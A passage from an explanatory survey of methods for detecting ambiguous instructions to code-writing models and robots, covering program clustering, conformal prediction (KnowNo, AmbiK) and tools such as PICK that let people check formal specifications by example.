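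Richter and Papadakis checked this by running ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini as the programmer and a language model simulating a user who knew the intended program and could answer follow-up questions. "Wrong, no question" in the table is the share of tasks for which the first ten programs gave the same wrong answer, so the dialogue never started.

| Altered tasks | Correct without questions | Correct after dialogue | Correct with original wording | Wrong, no question |
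|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% |

Asking questions helped on every benchmark, and on HumanEval it recovered almost all the performance lost to unclear wording. HumanEval's descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which make up for some of the missing information. On MBPP, a large performance gap remained even after the programs stopped giving different results.

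Part of that gap comes from questions about the wrong thing, because ClarifyGPT's procedure can ask only about differences between the programs it has. If two programs share a basic misunderstanding but treat an empty list differently, the question will be about empty lists. Once the user answers, the programs agree, and the machine returns a wrong program with no warning. The share of ambiguous MBPP tasks whose programs formed a single wrong cluster rose from 23.0% before any question to 37.3% after one and 48.7% by the end of the dialogue.

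The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Richter and Papadakis also point out that artificial alterations may not resemble the mistakes people make when writing requests, and that all the tasks were in Python. But their results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. With 25 samples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a single cluster for 53% to 62% of the altered MBPP tasks, more than either of the other models.

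### How many samples would be enough

More samples would find some of the missing clusters. Suppose that 1% of the programs a model would write for a request belong to a second cluster. The chance that *k* independent samples all miss it is 0.99 to the power *k*. To bring that chance down to 5%, *k* must be at least

log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so the machine needs 299 samples, which Richter and Papadakis round to 300. In general, if *ε* is the share of programs that the machine is willing to miss and *δ* the accepted chance of being wrong about it, it needs log *δ* / log(1 − *ε*) samples, rounded up.

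By the same formula, if ten sampled programs all agree, we can rule out with 95% confidence only a second cluster that makes up more than about 26% of what the model would write. With 25 samples that all agree, that threshold falls to about 11%.

At the prices Richter and Papadakis paid, ten samples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of MBPP's 378 tasks cost about $13, or three cents per task, and 300 samples per task would have cost more than $391, or about one dollar per task. A dollar is a small price for checking one command that could destroy a company's backups, but too much for a coding assistant that writes thousands of functions. The machine can save money by stopping as soon as two programs disagree, but every clear request still incurs the full cost because its programs all agree.

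In practice, the benefit of drawing more samples shrinks quickly. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP tasks, the rate of detrimental collapse fell from 19.6% with five samples to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. Raising the temperature setting from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the model's output more random, lowered the rate from 15.1% to 10.3% without requiring more samples.

The calculation accounts only for the programs a model would eventually write, and these may not cover every reading the request permits. If the model would never write a script in which the age limit covers only the backups, even 300 samples will miss that reading. The test inputs must also expose the differences between programs. When Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmarks' own inputs with 1,000 generated by a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of detrimental collapse rose slightly on most of the altered benchmarks,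 because the new inputs made some different programs look the same.

### Two errors with different causes

The cluster count can be wrong in two ways.

| | One cluster | Several clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Clear request | No warning needed | False alarm, because some programs contain mistakes |
| Ambiguous request | Missed ambiguity, because the model always makes the same choice | Correct warning |

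The number of distinct programs can suggest ambiguity even when the request is clear. If nine scripts delete files older than 30 days and one mistakenly also deletes files exactly 30 days old, the machine finds two clusters. Researchers also use the same measurement to estimate whether a program is correct, and *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation* does so with programs from several models. Because the number rises both when the request is unclear and when a program contains a mistake, the user can't tell from it which has happened.

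Finding several clusters is still useful. If the user cares about the difference between them, at most one can be right, so with clusters of 5, 3 and 2, at least half of the ten scripts do something the user didn't want. A machine about to delete files should stop whether the request was ambiguous or the programs contain mistakes, but the next step depends on the cause. A mistake calls for a better program, and asking the user about it wastes a question. When Jia and colleagues adapted ClarifyGPT to answer its own questions from the examples in a request, it generated five about the vowel exercise. Four were irrelevant to any real difference in meaning, and the answer to the fifth was inconclusive.

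In Richter and Papadakis's results for LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the generated programs converged on a wrong answer for 18% to 32% of tasks even with the original wording, and making the wording unclear hardly changed the rate. Most of those failures probably have more to do with difficult problems than with ambiguous descriptions. On MBPP, the rate rose by a factor of 1.45 to 5.53 when only the description changed, so the wording is a much more likely cause there.

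Running the programs again can sometimes identify a false alarm. A small cluster of programs is more likely to be a mistake than a reading if it fails an example in the request or disappears when another model writes the programs. Missed ambiguity is harder to handle because the programs don't disagree. The machine has to get another reading from elsewhere, such as a grammar, a model trained to list readings, or a prompt that shows the model its first reading and asks for a different one.

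### Writing the request in two languages

Another option is to have the model express the request in a different language. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, wanted to know when to trust a formal specification, a logical formula that states which outputs are acceptable for each input. They had the same difficulty with repeated samples, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

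In one HumanEval task, a program must find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 formulas, of which only five were correct. The largest cluster, which a vote would have chosen, had eight formulas that always accepted −1, even for a list such as 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, where the second number is smaller than the first.

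To fix this, Dai and colleagues make the model write the specification in two artificial languages that it can't translate between piece by piece. They call these contrapuntal languages, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. A program first collects ten ordinary formulas for the task and cuts them into fragments, which become the vocabulary of the two languages. It chooses the cuts so that both languages can express all ten formulas, but never with the same structure.

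Two languages can divide the rule "if a file is old, delete it" into different building blocks. One might have a block for "if a file is old, then …" and another for "delete it", while the other has separate blocks for "if … then …", "a file is old" and "delete it". Both can express the rule, but the first needs two blocks and the second three, so swapping one block for another won't turn one version into the other.

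The model then writes ten specifications in each language. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, tries to prove that a specification in one language is equivalent to one in the other. If it succeeds, the system accepts the specification. Unlike a comparison of programs on a set of tests, the proof covers every possible input.

With GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, 50.4% of the specifications that this method accepted were correct, compared with 26.4% for voting. On HumanEval+, the figures were 43.5% and 35.6%. A specification counted as correct if it allowed every right output in the tests and rejected at least one wrong output from each of a set of faulty programs. The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

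Using two languages reduced shared mistakes but didn't eliminate them. When two ordinary formulas for a HumanEval+ task were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time, compared with 21.9% for a pair from different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Both languages take their vocabulary from the ten starting formulas, so a misunderstanding shared by all ten can still affect both.

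The method also produced a specification for only 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting produced one for 73% and 49%. This strictness is useful to someone who wants a reliable specification, but it makes a failure to agree a poor sign of ambiguity, because a machine that asked the user after each failure would ask about most requests. Many of the failures were unrelated to the wording and occurred because the model wrote invalid formulas or the solver ran out of time.

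A disagreement is more informative when each language gives a consistent answer and the two answers differ. Dai and colleagues found such a case in their results. Task 154 in HumanEval is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but the task doesn't specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. One could argue for "true" because an empty word is part of every word, or for "false" because there is nothing to find.

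| How Qwen3.6-Flash wrote the specification | "True" for an empty word | "False" for an empty word | Other specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formulas | 13 | 2 | 7, all different |
| First language | 0 or 1 | 8 | 1 or 2 |
| Second language | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary formulas already formed nine clusters, so a simple count would have raised a warning here. But the "false" reading had only two formulas and was easy to overlook among seven others that occurred once each. In the first language "false" was the clear favourite, while in the second "true" was unanimous, so a machine that used only the second would have found no ambiguity. A machine that compared the favourites from both languages could find the one input to ask the user about. Dai and colleagues present this as a single case and leave it to later work to determine how often such a disagreement points to real ambiguity.

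## Robots that ask when more than one action remains possible

The number of distinct programs can indicate that a command is ambiguous, but nobody knows in advance how often this indicator will fail. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, lets a designer choose an error rate beforehand. For example, the designer can require that the actions a robot is considering include the right one for at least 85% of commands. The method works with any model, however unreliable its confidence, but it needs examples of similar commands with known right answers.

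### From labelled examples to a threshold

Each calibration example consists of a command, a list of options and a person's label for the right option. The example's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a high score means that confidence was low.

Suppose there are nine examples, sorted by score, and the designer wants to keep the right option 80% of the time. These numbers are invented.

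| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the right option | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Score | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

With *N* examples and an accepted error rate of *ε*, the designer takes the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.79. This value is called *q̂*. For a new command *x*, the prediction set *C*(*x*) contains every option *y* in which the model's confidence *f*(*x*, *y*) is high enough:

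*C*(*x*) = { *y* : *f*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 1 − *q̂* }

The threshold is therefore 1 − 0.79 = 0.21, and the guarantee is that

P(the right option is in *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *ε*.

If the new command comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The right option stays in the set if the score lands in one of the first eight places, which happens 80% of the time. This percentage doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A worse model would have less confidence in the right options, so the threshold would fall and more options would pass.

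Stricter rates need more examples. For 95%, the formula requires a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the robot would have to keep every option. The log example's 0.5% limit on missing readings needs at least 199 labelled commands to guarantee, and with exactly 199, the threshold depends only on the command with the worst score.

### KnowNo and the two bowls

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to robots that plan with a language model. In its system, KnowNo, the model receives the command and a written list of the objects in view, and proposes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds a fifth choice, E, "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to choose the correct one, and uses the probability the model gives each letter as its confidence in that choice. Comparing letters is fairer than comparing whole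 sentences, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

In one example, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The model gives a score of 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and 0.41 to putting the metal one in. Putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin gets 0.08, and putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin gets 0.03. Only the first two actions score above the threshold of 0.21 from the calibration above, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" If only one action had remained, the robot would have gone ahead without asking. A robot that always took the most likely action would have chosen the plastic bowl by a margin of only 0.03, and microwaving the metal bowl could have started a fire.

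Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. An unlucky sample could still produce a poor threshold, so they calibrated for a slightly higher rate than they needed, about 89% for a target of 85%. This made them 99% sure that the threshold would meet the target on later commands.

The KnowNo paper compares its method with a simple rule that adds options, from most to least likely, until their confidences sum to a chosen total. That rule works as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate. In a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls, commands left out a number or a position by using phrases such as "a few blocks" or "next to the green bowl". Over 200 trials for each kind of ambiguity, KnowNo came closest overall to the target of 85%.

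In one trial with real robots, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit but not sweets, and the model was given only some of those preferences. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with an apple and a bottle of water on the counter, fetched objects or threw them away, sometimes in response to instructions such as "it is rotten".

| Task and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
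|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, simple rule | None | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, never asking | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simple rule | None | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asking | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues tuned the simple rule to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo, so the two methods can be compared by how often they asked. KnowNo's rate of asking was 14 percentage points lower in the kitchen and 8 points lower in sorting. It still asked in most trials, but the researchers had made many of the commands ambiguous on purpose. In a further test with two robot arms, every command was ambiguous and the robot asked 92% of the time.

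### Jobs with several steps

The sorting task required extending the method because its steps depend on one another. If a robot has an independent 15% chance of ruling out the right action at each of three steps, it keeps the right action at all three only 61% of the time.

KnowNo treats a whole job as one calibration example and uses the lowest confidence among its right actions. A job with confidences of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.70 counts as 0.35. The designer calculates the threshold from these minimums and applies it at every step. If the lowest confidence in a new job passes, the others do too, so the right action stays in the set at every step for the chosen share of jobs. The robot can also decide one step at a time, without knowing the later steps.

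The robot asks more questions on longer jobs. A longer job is more likely to include a step the model is unsure about, so the threshold falls and more wrong options pass at every step. In the sorting trials, the robot asked at 58% of steps, compared with 72% under the simple rule.

Some steps have more than one acceptable action. If a person wants a soda and either the Coke or the Sprite will do, KnowNo counts only the acceptable option the model is most confident in. The set then contains at least one acceptable drink at the chosen rate, and the robot may fetch the Coke without mentioning the Sprite.

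### What an 85% guarantee leaves out

The rate is an average over commands like those used for calibration. If a robot calibrated in an office kitchen moves to a family home, the guarantee no longer applies, and the calculation does not detect the change.

Even in the same kitchen, a robot that meets its average success rate can fail mostly on the commands it carries out without asking, when nobody has a chance to stop it. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to decide when a group of language models should defer to a person, warns that a single remaining option may still be wrong. Suppose a robot receives 100 commands, acts on 50 without asking and asks about the other 50. An 85% guarantee allows 15 failures, and all 15 could be among the 50 commands it acted on without asking, so it would be wrong on 30% of them.

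Some types of command can also fail more often than others. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026), about searching for pictures with an image and a sentence, calculates a separate threshold for each type of query because a single threshold gives uneven results. A file assistant could have a separate threshold for deletions, but it would need a separate set of labelled deletions to calculate it.

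The robot can keep only the options the model has written. KnowNo's option E helps because a person labels it as correct whenever the four proposals are all wrong, and the robot can then ask for the missing action. But E stays in the set only if the model gives it enough confidence. If a model proposed four versions of reading A for the log command and gave them nearly all its confidence, reading B would be missing and E would probably fall below the threshold.

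Success also depends on the person's answers and the robot's abilities. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes a correct answer to every question. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They also assume that the written list of objects is complete and that the robot can carry out its plans. The kitchen robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of tasks.

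A prediction set can be large even when the command is unambiguous. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks, the plans were still right 87% of the time, but the rate of asking rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B, regardless of the options' content. The threshold dropped to compensate, so people had to answer more questions. The number of program clusters can also be high when the command is unambiguous.

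The calculation also doesn't account for danger, so heating the metal bowl and fetching the wrong soda each count as one failure. *MIGU* (2026) describes a robot that instead compares the expected values of asking and acting.

### A harder kitchen

KnowNo's kitchen tasks were short and usually involved only three or four objects. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more demanding test, entirely in text. Its kitchens have about 23 objects on average, and its plans take about seven actions. It has 1,000 pairs of tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. In one pair, the robot is asked to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" in the clear version but just "a mug" in the ambiguous one, and the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. Language models wrote the tasks, and the researchers checked them by hand.

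The dataset divides the ambiguous tasks by what the robot needs to know. In 42% of them, the answer depends on the person's preference, as with the mugs, so the robot should ask. In another 42.5%, common sense is enough, such as when choosing a toaster to toast bread. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as finding a plate that can go in the microwave. A question about common sense or safety counts as a mistake in the scoring, although Ivanova and colleagues consider an obvious question more forgivable when safety is at stake.

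They calibrated three methods on 100 tasks, with a target of 80%, and tested them on 800 others. The first was KnowNo. The second, LAP, also accounts for whether an action is possible and safe. The third, LofreeCP, doesn't need the model's internal probabilities because it measures confidence mainly by how often an option appears when the model answers repeatedly. The table gives the share of tasks on which the robot would have asked.

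| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

An ideal robot would have 100% in the preference column and 0% in the others. Every method in the table asked about preferences no more often than about clear tasks, so a user could not take a question from one of these robots as a sign that the command was ambiguous. LAP never asked with three of the models tested, and with Llama 3 it asked roughly 8% or 9% of the time for every type of task.

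Comparing the two versions of each task gives a similar result. With Llama 3, KnowNo produced a larger prediction set for the ambiguous version in 40% of pairs and LofreeCP did so in 44%, rates that sets of random sizes could match.

Most of the methods rarely led to a question. Ivanova and colleagues think this is because the models, especially the GPT models, assigned much higher confidence to one option than to the others. The options left in the prediction set were often wrong. The researchers listed words that the right action should contain, such as "glass" for a glass container, and counted how many appeared in the set. KnowNo with GPT-4 included 9% of them on clear tasks and 2% on preference tasks. When GPT-4 instead gave one answer and labelled it "certain" or "uncertain", the figures were 69% and 33%, but its labels never led to a question.

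These figures are hard to reconcile with a target of 80%. Matching words isn't the same as keeping the right option, and no threshold can keep an option the model never wrote. But a calibrated system should respond to a bad model by asking more, as KnowNo did with GPT-3.5 in the original trials, and here it asked no questions. The researchers' setup or scoring may therefore explain part of the failure. When they ran KnowNo on its own 300 kitchen tasks with a version of GPT-3.5, it succeeded 79% of the time and asked 85% of the time, close to the original results.

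All four models are also several generations old. The results are better evidence that the method's performance depends on the tasks and the model than that no robot could pass the test.

### Acting, asking or learning

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do anything it can describe. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption, so their robot can distinguish an unclear command from one it lacks the skill to carry out.

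The robot's control program learned its movements from human demonstrations. Given a command, the program generates ten possible movements, and another model predicts what the camera would see after each one. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, describes each predicted outcome in a sentence. The system merges identical descriptions and adds "none of the above" as a choice. A vision-language model then assigns a confidence to each choice, and the system uses conformal prediction to select which ones to keep.

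One illustration involves a robot that can put a block into either of the two back holes in a board.

| Command | Back left hole | Back right hole | Insertion fails | None of the above | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the block in the hole in the back left corner" | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Acts |
| "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Asks whether the person wants left or right |
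| "Put the block in the front left hole" | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.87 | Requests retraining |

When only "none of the above" remains, a person takes the controls and guides the robot through the movement. The system trains a small additional model on the corrections, then must be recalibrated because the robot's movements have changed. Rosie, the robot that moved foam blocks, also asked to be taught, but without using a statistical threshold.

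Yuan and colleagues also changed the score. KnowNo tries to keep at least one acceptable option in the set. They instead base the score on the acceptable option with the lowest confidence, so that the set contains all the acceptable options at the chosen rate. If a person says "put the cup in a bin" and there are two bins, both should remain and the robot should ask. This suits commands whose readings have different consequences, but it would also make the robot ask about the Coke and the Sprite.

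A model asked directly for its confidence is often too sure. If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, it may choose that hole without considering that the person could be left-handed. The researchers therefore make the model list the possible intentions first, with a probability for each, and then judge the options separately under each intention. If *θ* is an intention, the confidence in option *y* is

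P(*y*) = Σ P(*y* | *θ*) P(*θ*), summed over the intentions.

For example, if the model assigns a 10% probability to the person being left-handed, and no movement reaches the left-hand hole, about 10% goes to "none of the above". The model has in effect listed the readings before considering what the robot can do. This method gave the best balance between keeping the right options and avoiding needless questions. Prompting the model to reason step by step was less successful, because it often classed everything as ambiguous and produced a question almost every time.

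For each of two real tasks, the researchers calibrated the system on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. They then ran 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones. The table shows how often the robot completed the task as the person intended.

| Method | Cup into bin, clear | Cup into bin, ambiguous | Block into hole, clear | Block into hole, ambiguous |
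|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control program alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Model chooses a movement, no calibration | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| Calibrated, with questions and retraining | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

Questions helped most with ambiguous instructions, as expected, but each 15-point gain amounts to only three trials. The average after retraining was 85% for the cup and about 73% for the block, which demands more precision. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the model that predicts outcomes, since their guarantee assumes that the model's predictions and the written descriptions are correct.

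*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* also breaks down the robot's failures, which is more relevant to safety. Without calibration, the robot chose a movement that failed or went to the wrong bin in 8 of the 20 ambiguous cup trials. With calibration and questions, this happened in 2 trials, and in another 5 the robot rightly asked for human control. After retraining, it no longer needed that help, but having learned to do more also gave it more chances to do the wrong thing, and the number of wrong movements rose to 4.

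The system needed less physical help than the alternatives. In the cup task, people controlled the robot for 6% of the time, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot requested help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. However, the researchers counted each spoken question as a single time step, which makes questions seem to take almost no time.

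The tests were also easier than working in a real kitchen. Each task had two possible destinations, so a question never had to distinguish more than two readings. The test instructions for the cup came from the same 80 sentences used in calibration, although the robot generated new movements each time. The trials therefore don't show whether the threshold would hold if a person phrased the request in a new way.

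## How well people choose the reading they meant

A question settles an ambiguity only if the person can recognize the right answer. That was easy when a robot had to choose between two bins, because the person could picture both results. Many readings differ in less visible ways, and most people who give commands can't read the formulas that express the difference.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people check such formulas. The formulas were written in temporal logic, a language for rules about the order and timing of events. They limited how a team could move in a simple game of capture the flag. The 62 participants had to decide whether each set of rules was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game. Each participant judged 30 cases, which showed the rules as a formula, as English text or as a decision tree. On average they were right 45%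 of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants liked the English version best, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. They tended to approve the rules they saw. When the rules left open a way to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Those who knew formal logic scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

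In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples helps people do better. They gave 55 people a similar game and had some of them draw routes on the map before answering. To call a rule set valid, these participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed it, and to call it invalid, one losing route. Accuracy was 67% for those who got feedback on whether their routes obeyed the rules, 66% for those who drew routes without feedback and 62% for those who drew none, compared with 50% for guessing. The differences between the three groups were not significant. The analysis left out participants who had given up, so the true figures may be lower.

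### Four ways to show a reading

A machine can show reading B of the log command, in which the age limit covers only the backups, in at least four ways.

| Display | What the administrator sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | log OR (backup AND older than 30 days) | The administrator misreads it |
| Paraphrase | "Delete every log, and delete backups older than 30 days" | The English is ambiguous or doesn't match the formula |
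| Distinguishing scenario | "A log from last week: delete or keep?" | The case covers only one difference |
| Result | A list of the 132 files that would go | The 50 recent logs are easy to overlook |

A distinguishing scenario is the easiest for the administrator to judge, because they don't have to imagine everything a rule permits. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of whether people trained in temporal logic understand it. Its participants judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula, and they were right more often than the capture-the-flag players. They also had more training and fewer possible answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

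Results are concrete too, but they can be large. A person checking the output of a database query may have to look up rows in several tables and redo a sum. A machine can get a result by running one reading, but it has to compare two readings to find a distinguishing scenario.

### Translating each phrase

Another way to make a formula easier to check is to break it into pieces. In *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a sentence into temporal logic and lists the translation of each phrase. The user can edit, add or delete these partial translations, and the model then rewrites the whole formula.

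Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult for a machine. The tool, using OpenAI's Codex model, translated 16 of them as the experts intended on its first attempt. Cosler and colleagues corrected 15 of the other 20 by changing the translations of phrases, which took at most three rounds per sentence.

One sentence required that whenever *a* holds, *b* must hold "in the next two steps". The expert meant that *b* must hold immediately or one step later, but the tool translated the phrase as X(X *b*), where X means "at the next step", which requires *b* exactly two steps later. A user has to know the notation to spot this mistake and type *b* | X *b* instead, with | for "or", so the score of 31 out of 36 shows what the tool can do for a person who already reads temporal logic.

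Cosler and colleagues' example of ambiguous brackets does not need a question, because the two readings are equivalent. The sentence was "a holds until b holds or always a holds". The expert wrote (*a* U *b*) | G *a*, where U means "until" and G means "at every step", while the tool wrote *a* U (*b* | G *a*). If *a* holds up to some point and at every step from then on, it always holds, so moving the brackets does not change which system behaviours satisfy the formula. A machine that merged equivalent readings first would have made the user's edit unnecessary.

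### Asking by showing a robot's path

In *Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery* (2019), Danas, Nelson and colleagues proposed that a robot should ask about paths instead of formulas. The robot finds the ten most likely translations of a command, looks for paths that fit one translation but not the others, and asks the person which path is right.

Their example is the command to avoid room 1 until going to landmark 1, which is inside the room. Under the correct formula, the robot must stay out of the room until it steps directly onto the landmark. A mistaken translation swaps the room and the landmark, so the robot only has to stay off the landmark until it has entered the room. If the robot enters by a distant door and then crosses the floor to the landmark, its path satisfies the mistaken formula but violates the correct one. A person can reject this path without seeing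 either formula.

The robot's first translation was right about 80% of the time, and the correct formula was among its top ten translations 98% to 99% of the time. To test whether people could pick out the correct one, Danas and colleagues had 100 crowd workers each make 38 judgements about whether a path fitted a command. They excluded the 36% of workers who scored below 68%, reasoning that about 40% of crowd workers don't make a genuine effort. From the remaining results, they concluded that a sincere user would be right 75% to 100% of the time. But some of the excluded workers may have tried and found the task hard.

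Danas and colleagues estimated that questions would raise the robot's accuracy from about 80% to between 94% and 99%, though they did not test the complete system. The estimate matches the result if users closed 75% to 100% of the 19-point gap in accuracy between the first translation and the top ten. This assumes that a wrong answer never replaces a translation that was already correct. If the robot asked about every command and users chose correctly 75% of the time, its accuracy would be about 74%, lower than the roughly 80% it reaches without asking.

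LTLTalk, which Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar published in 2020, builds temporal-logic formulas from an English description and an example of the right behaviour. As Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues explain in *Automating Requirements Formalization* (2026), it takes the two likeliest candidates, P and Q, and searches for a sequence of events, called a trace, that satisfies

(P ∧ ¬Q) ∨ (¬P ∧ Q).

Each LTLTalk question is about a trace that exactly one of two candidate formulas allows, so each answer rules out at least one candidate. LTLTalk therefore needs at most *n* − 1 questions for *n* candidates, the same limit as KWIK. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, add that LTLTalk's candidate set may not include the formula the user wants.

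### How PICK works

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thoroughly tested version of this idea. Its tool, PICK, works with three formal languages: temporal logic, access-control policies (which determine who may do what to which files), and regular expressions (patterns that match text).

A language model first proposes several candidates, usually about four. PICK groups equivalent candidates, finds cases on which the others disagree, and shows the user two cases at a time. The user accepts or rejects each case, or answers "unsure", which doesn't change the votes. Accepting a case upvotes every candidate that allows it and downvotes every candidate that forbids it. Rejecting a case downvotes the candidates that allow it but doesn't upvote the others, so no candidate can win only because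 the user disliked the rest. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. PICK stops when only one candidate remains and it has enough upvotes, or when no candidates remain.

Dates show why this is easier than reading the patterns. For valid dates in the form month/day/year, one of the four patterns in Prasad and colleagues' study treats long months, short months and February separately. Its part for April, June, September and November is

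```
(04|06|09|11)/(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])
```

The pattern looks careful, but this part accepts days up to 31. The pattern also gives January only 30 days, and it has no leap years. Of the other three patterns, one expects a two-digit year, one gives every month except February 30 days, and one accepts any digits in the right places. None is correct. A run of PICK could go like this, with "yes" where a pattern accepts the date:

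| Date shown | Two-digit year | 30-day months | Swapped months | Any digits | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01/31/2026 | No | No | No | Yes | Accept |
| 04/31/2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| 02/29/2028 | No | No | No | Yes | Accept |
| 02/30/2026 | No | No | No | Yes | Reject |

After two answers, the pattern with the swapped months has two downvotes and is eliminated. The answer about the 2028 leap day eliminates the patterns with two-digit years and 30-day months, and the answer about 30 February eliminates the last one. By answering four questions about the calendar, the user has found that every pattern is wrong. The user can then reword the request, and PICK applies the same four answers to the new candidates.

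If the user forgot that April has 30 days and accepted 04/31/2026, the pattern that accepts any digits would finish with one downvote and win instead, although it also accepts 99/99/9999. But in their studies, Prasad and colleagues required a winner to have at least four upvotes. The pattern would have only three, so PICK would show the user another string that the pattern accepts, quite possibly an absurd one.

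PICK can't use every formal language. To find a case that candidate A accepts and candidate B rejects, it needs to express "A and not B", so the language must be able to express the negation of any expression and the intersection of any two. PICK must also be able to decide whether two candidates are equivalent, and to generate examples in a reasonable time. Regular expressions and temporal logic meet these requirements, and a condition on a file's type and age would easily meet them. Access policies do too if the tool limits the number of people and files it considers. Programs in general do not, and neither does SQL, because no algorithm can always decide whether one SQL query's results contain another's.

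Prasad and colleagues add that, in practice, each case should be small and make sense on its own. Their more serious objection to using PICK with SQL is that a person has to judge a query's output against a whole database. They mention APEL, an earlier system that asked people to do this, whose users had trouble with some calculations even though the databases were fairly small.

A case can also separate two patterns and still be a poor question. The date 10-10-2012 may distinguish two patterns because of a technical detail, but it doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. PICK therefore also prompts the language model for cases that a person would find informative, such as 22-04-2012.

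### What happened when people used PICK

Prasad and colleagues compared three groups of 50 crowd workers on regular expressions and access policies. One group chose from a list of candidates and could also answer "none" or "unsure". The other two groups used PICK, one with the list visible and one with it hidden. The table shows the share of participants who found the right candidate, or who rejected all the candidates in the one task where none was right.

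| Task | List only | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates, no right candidate | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

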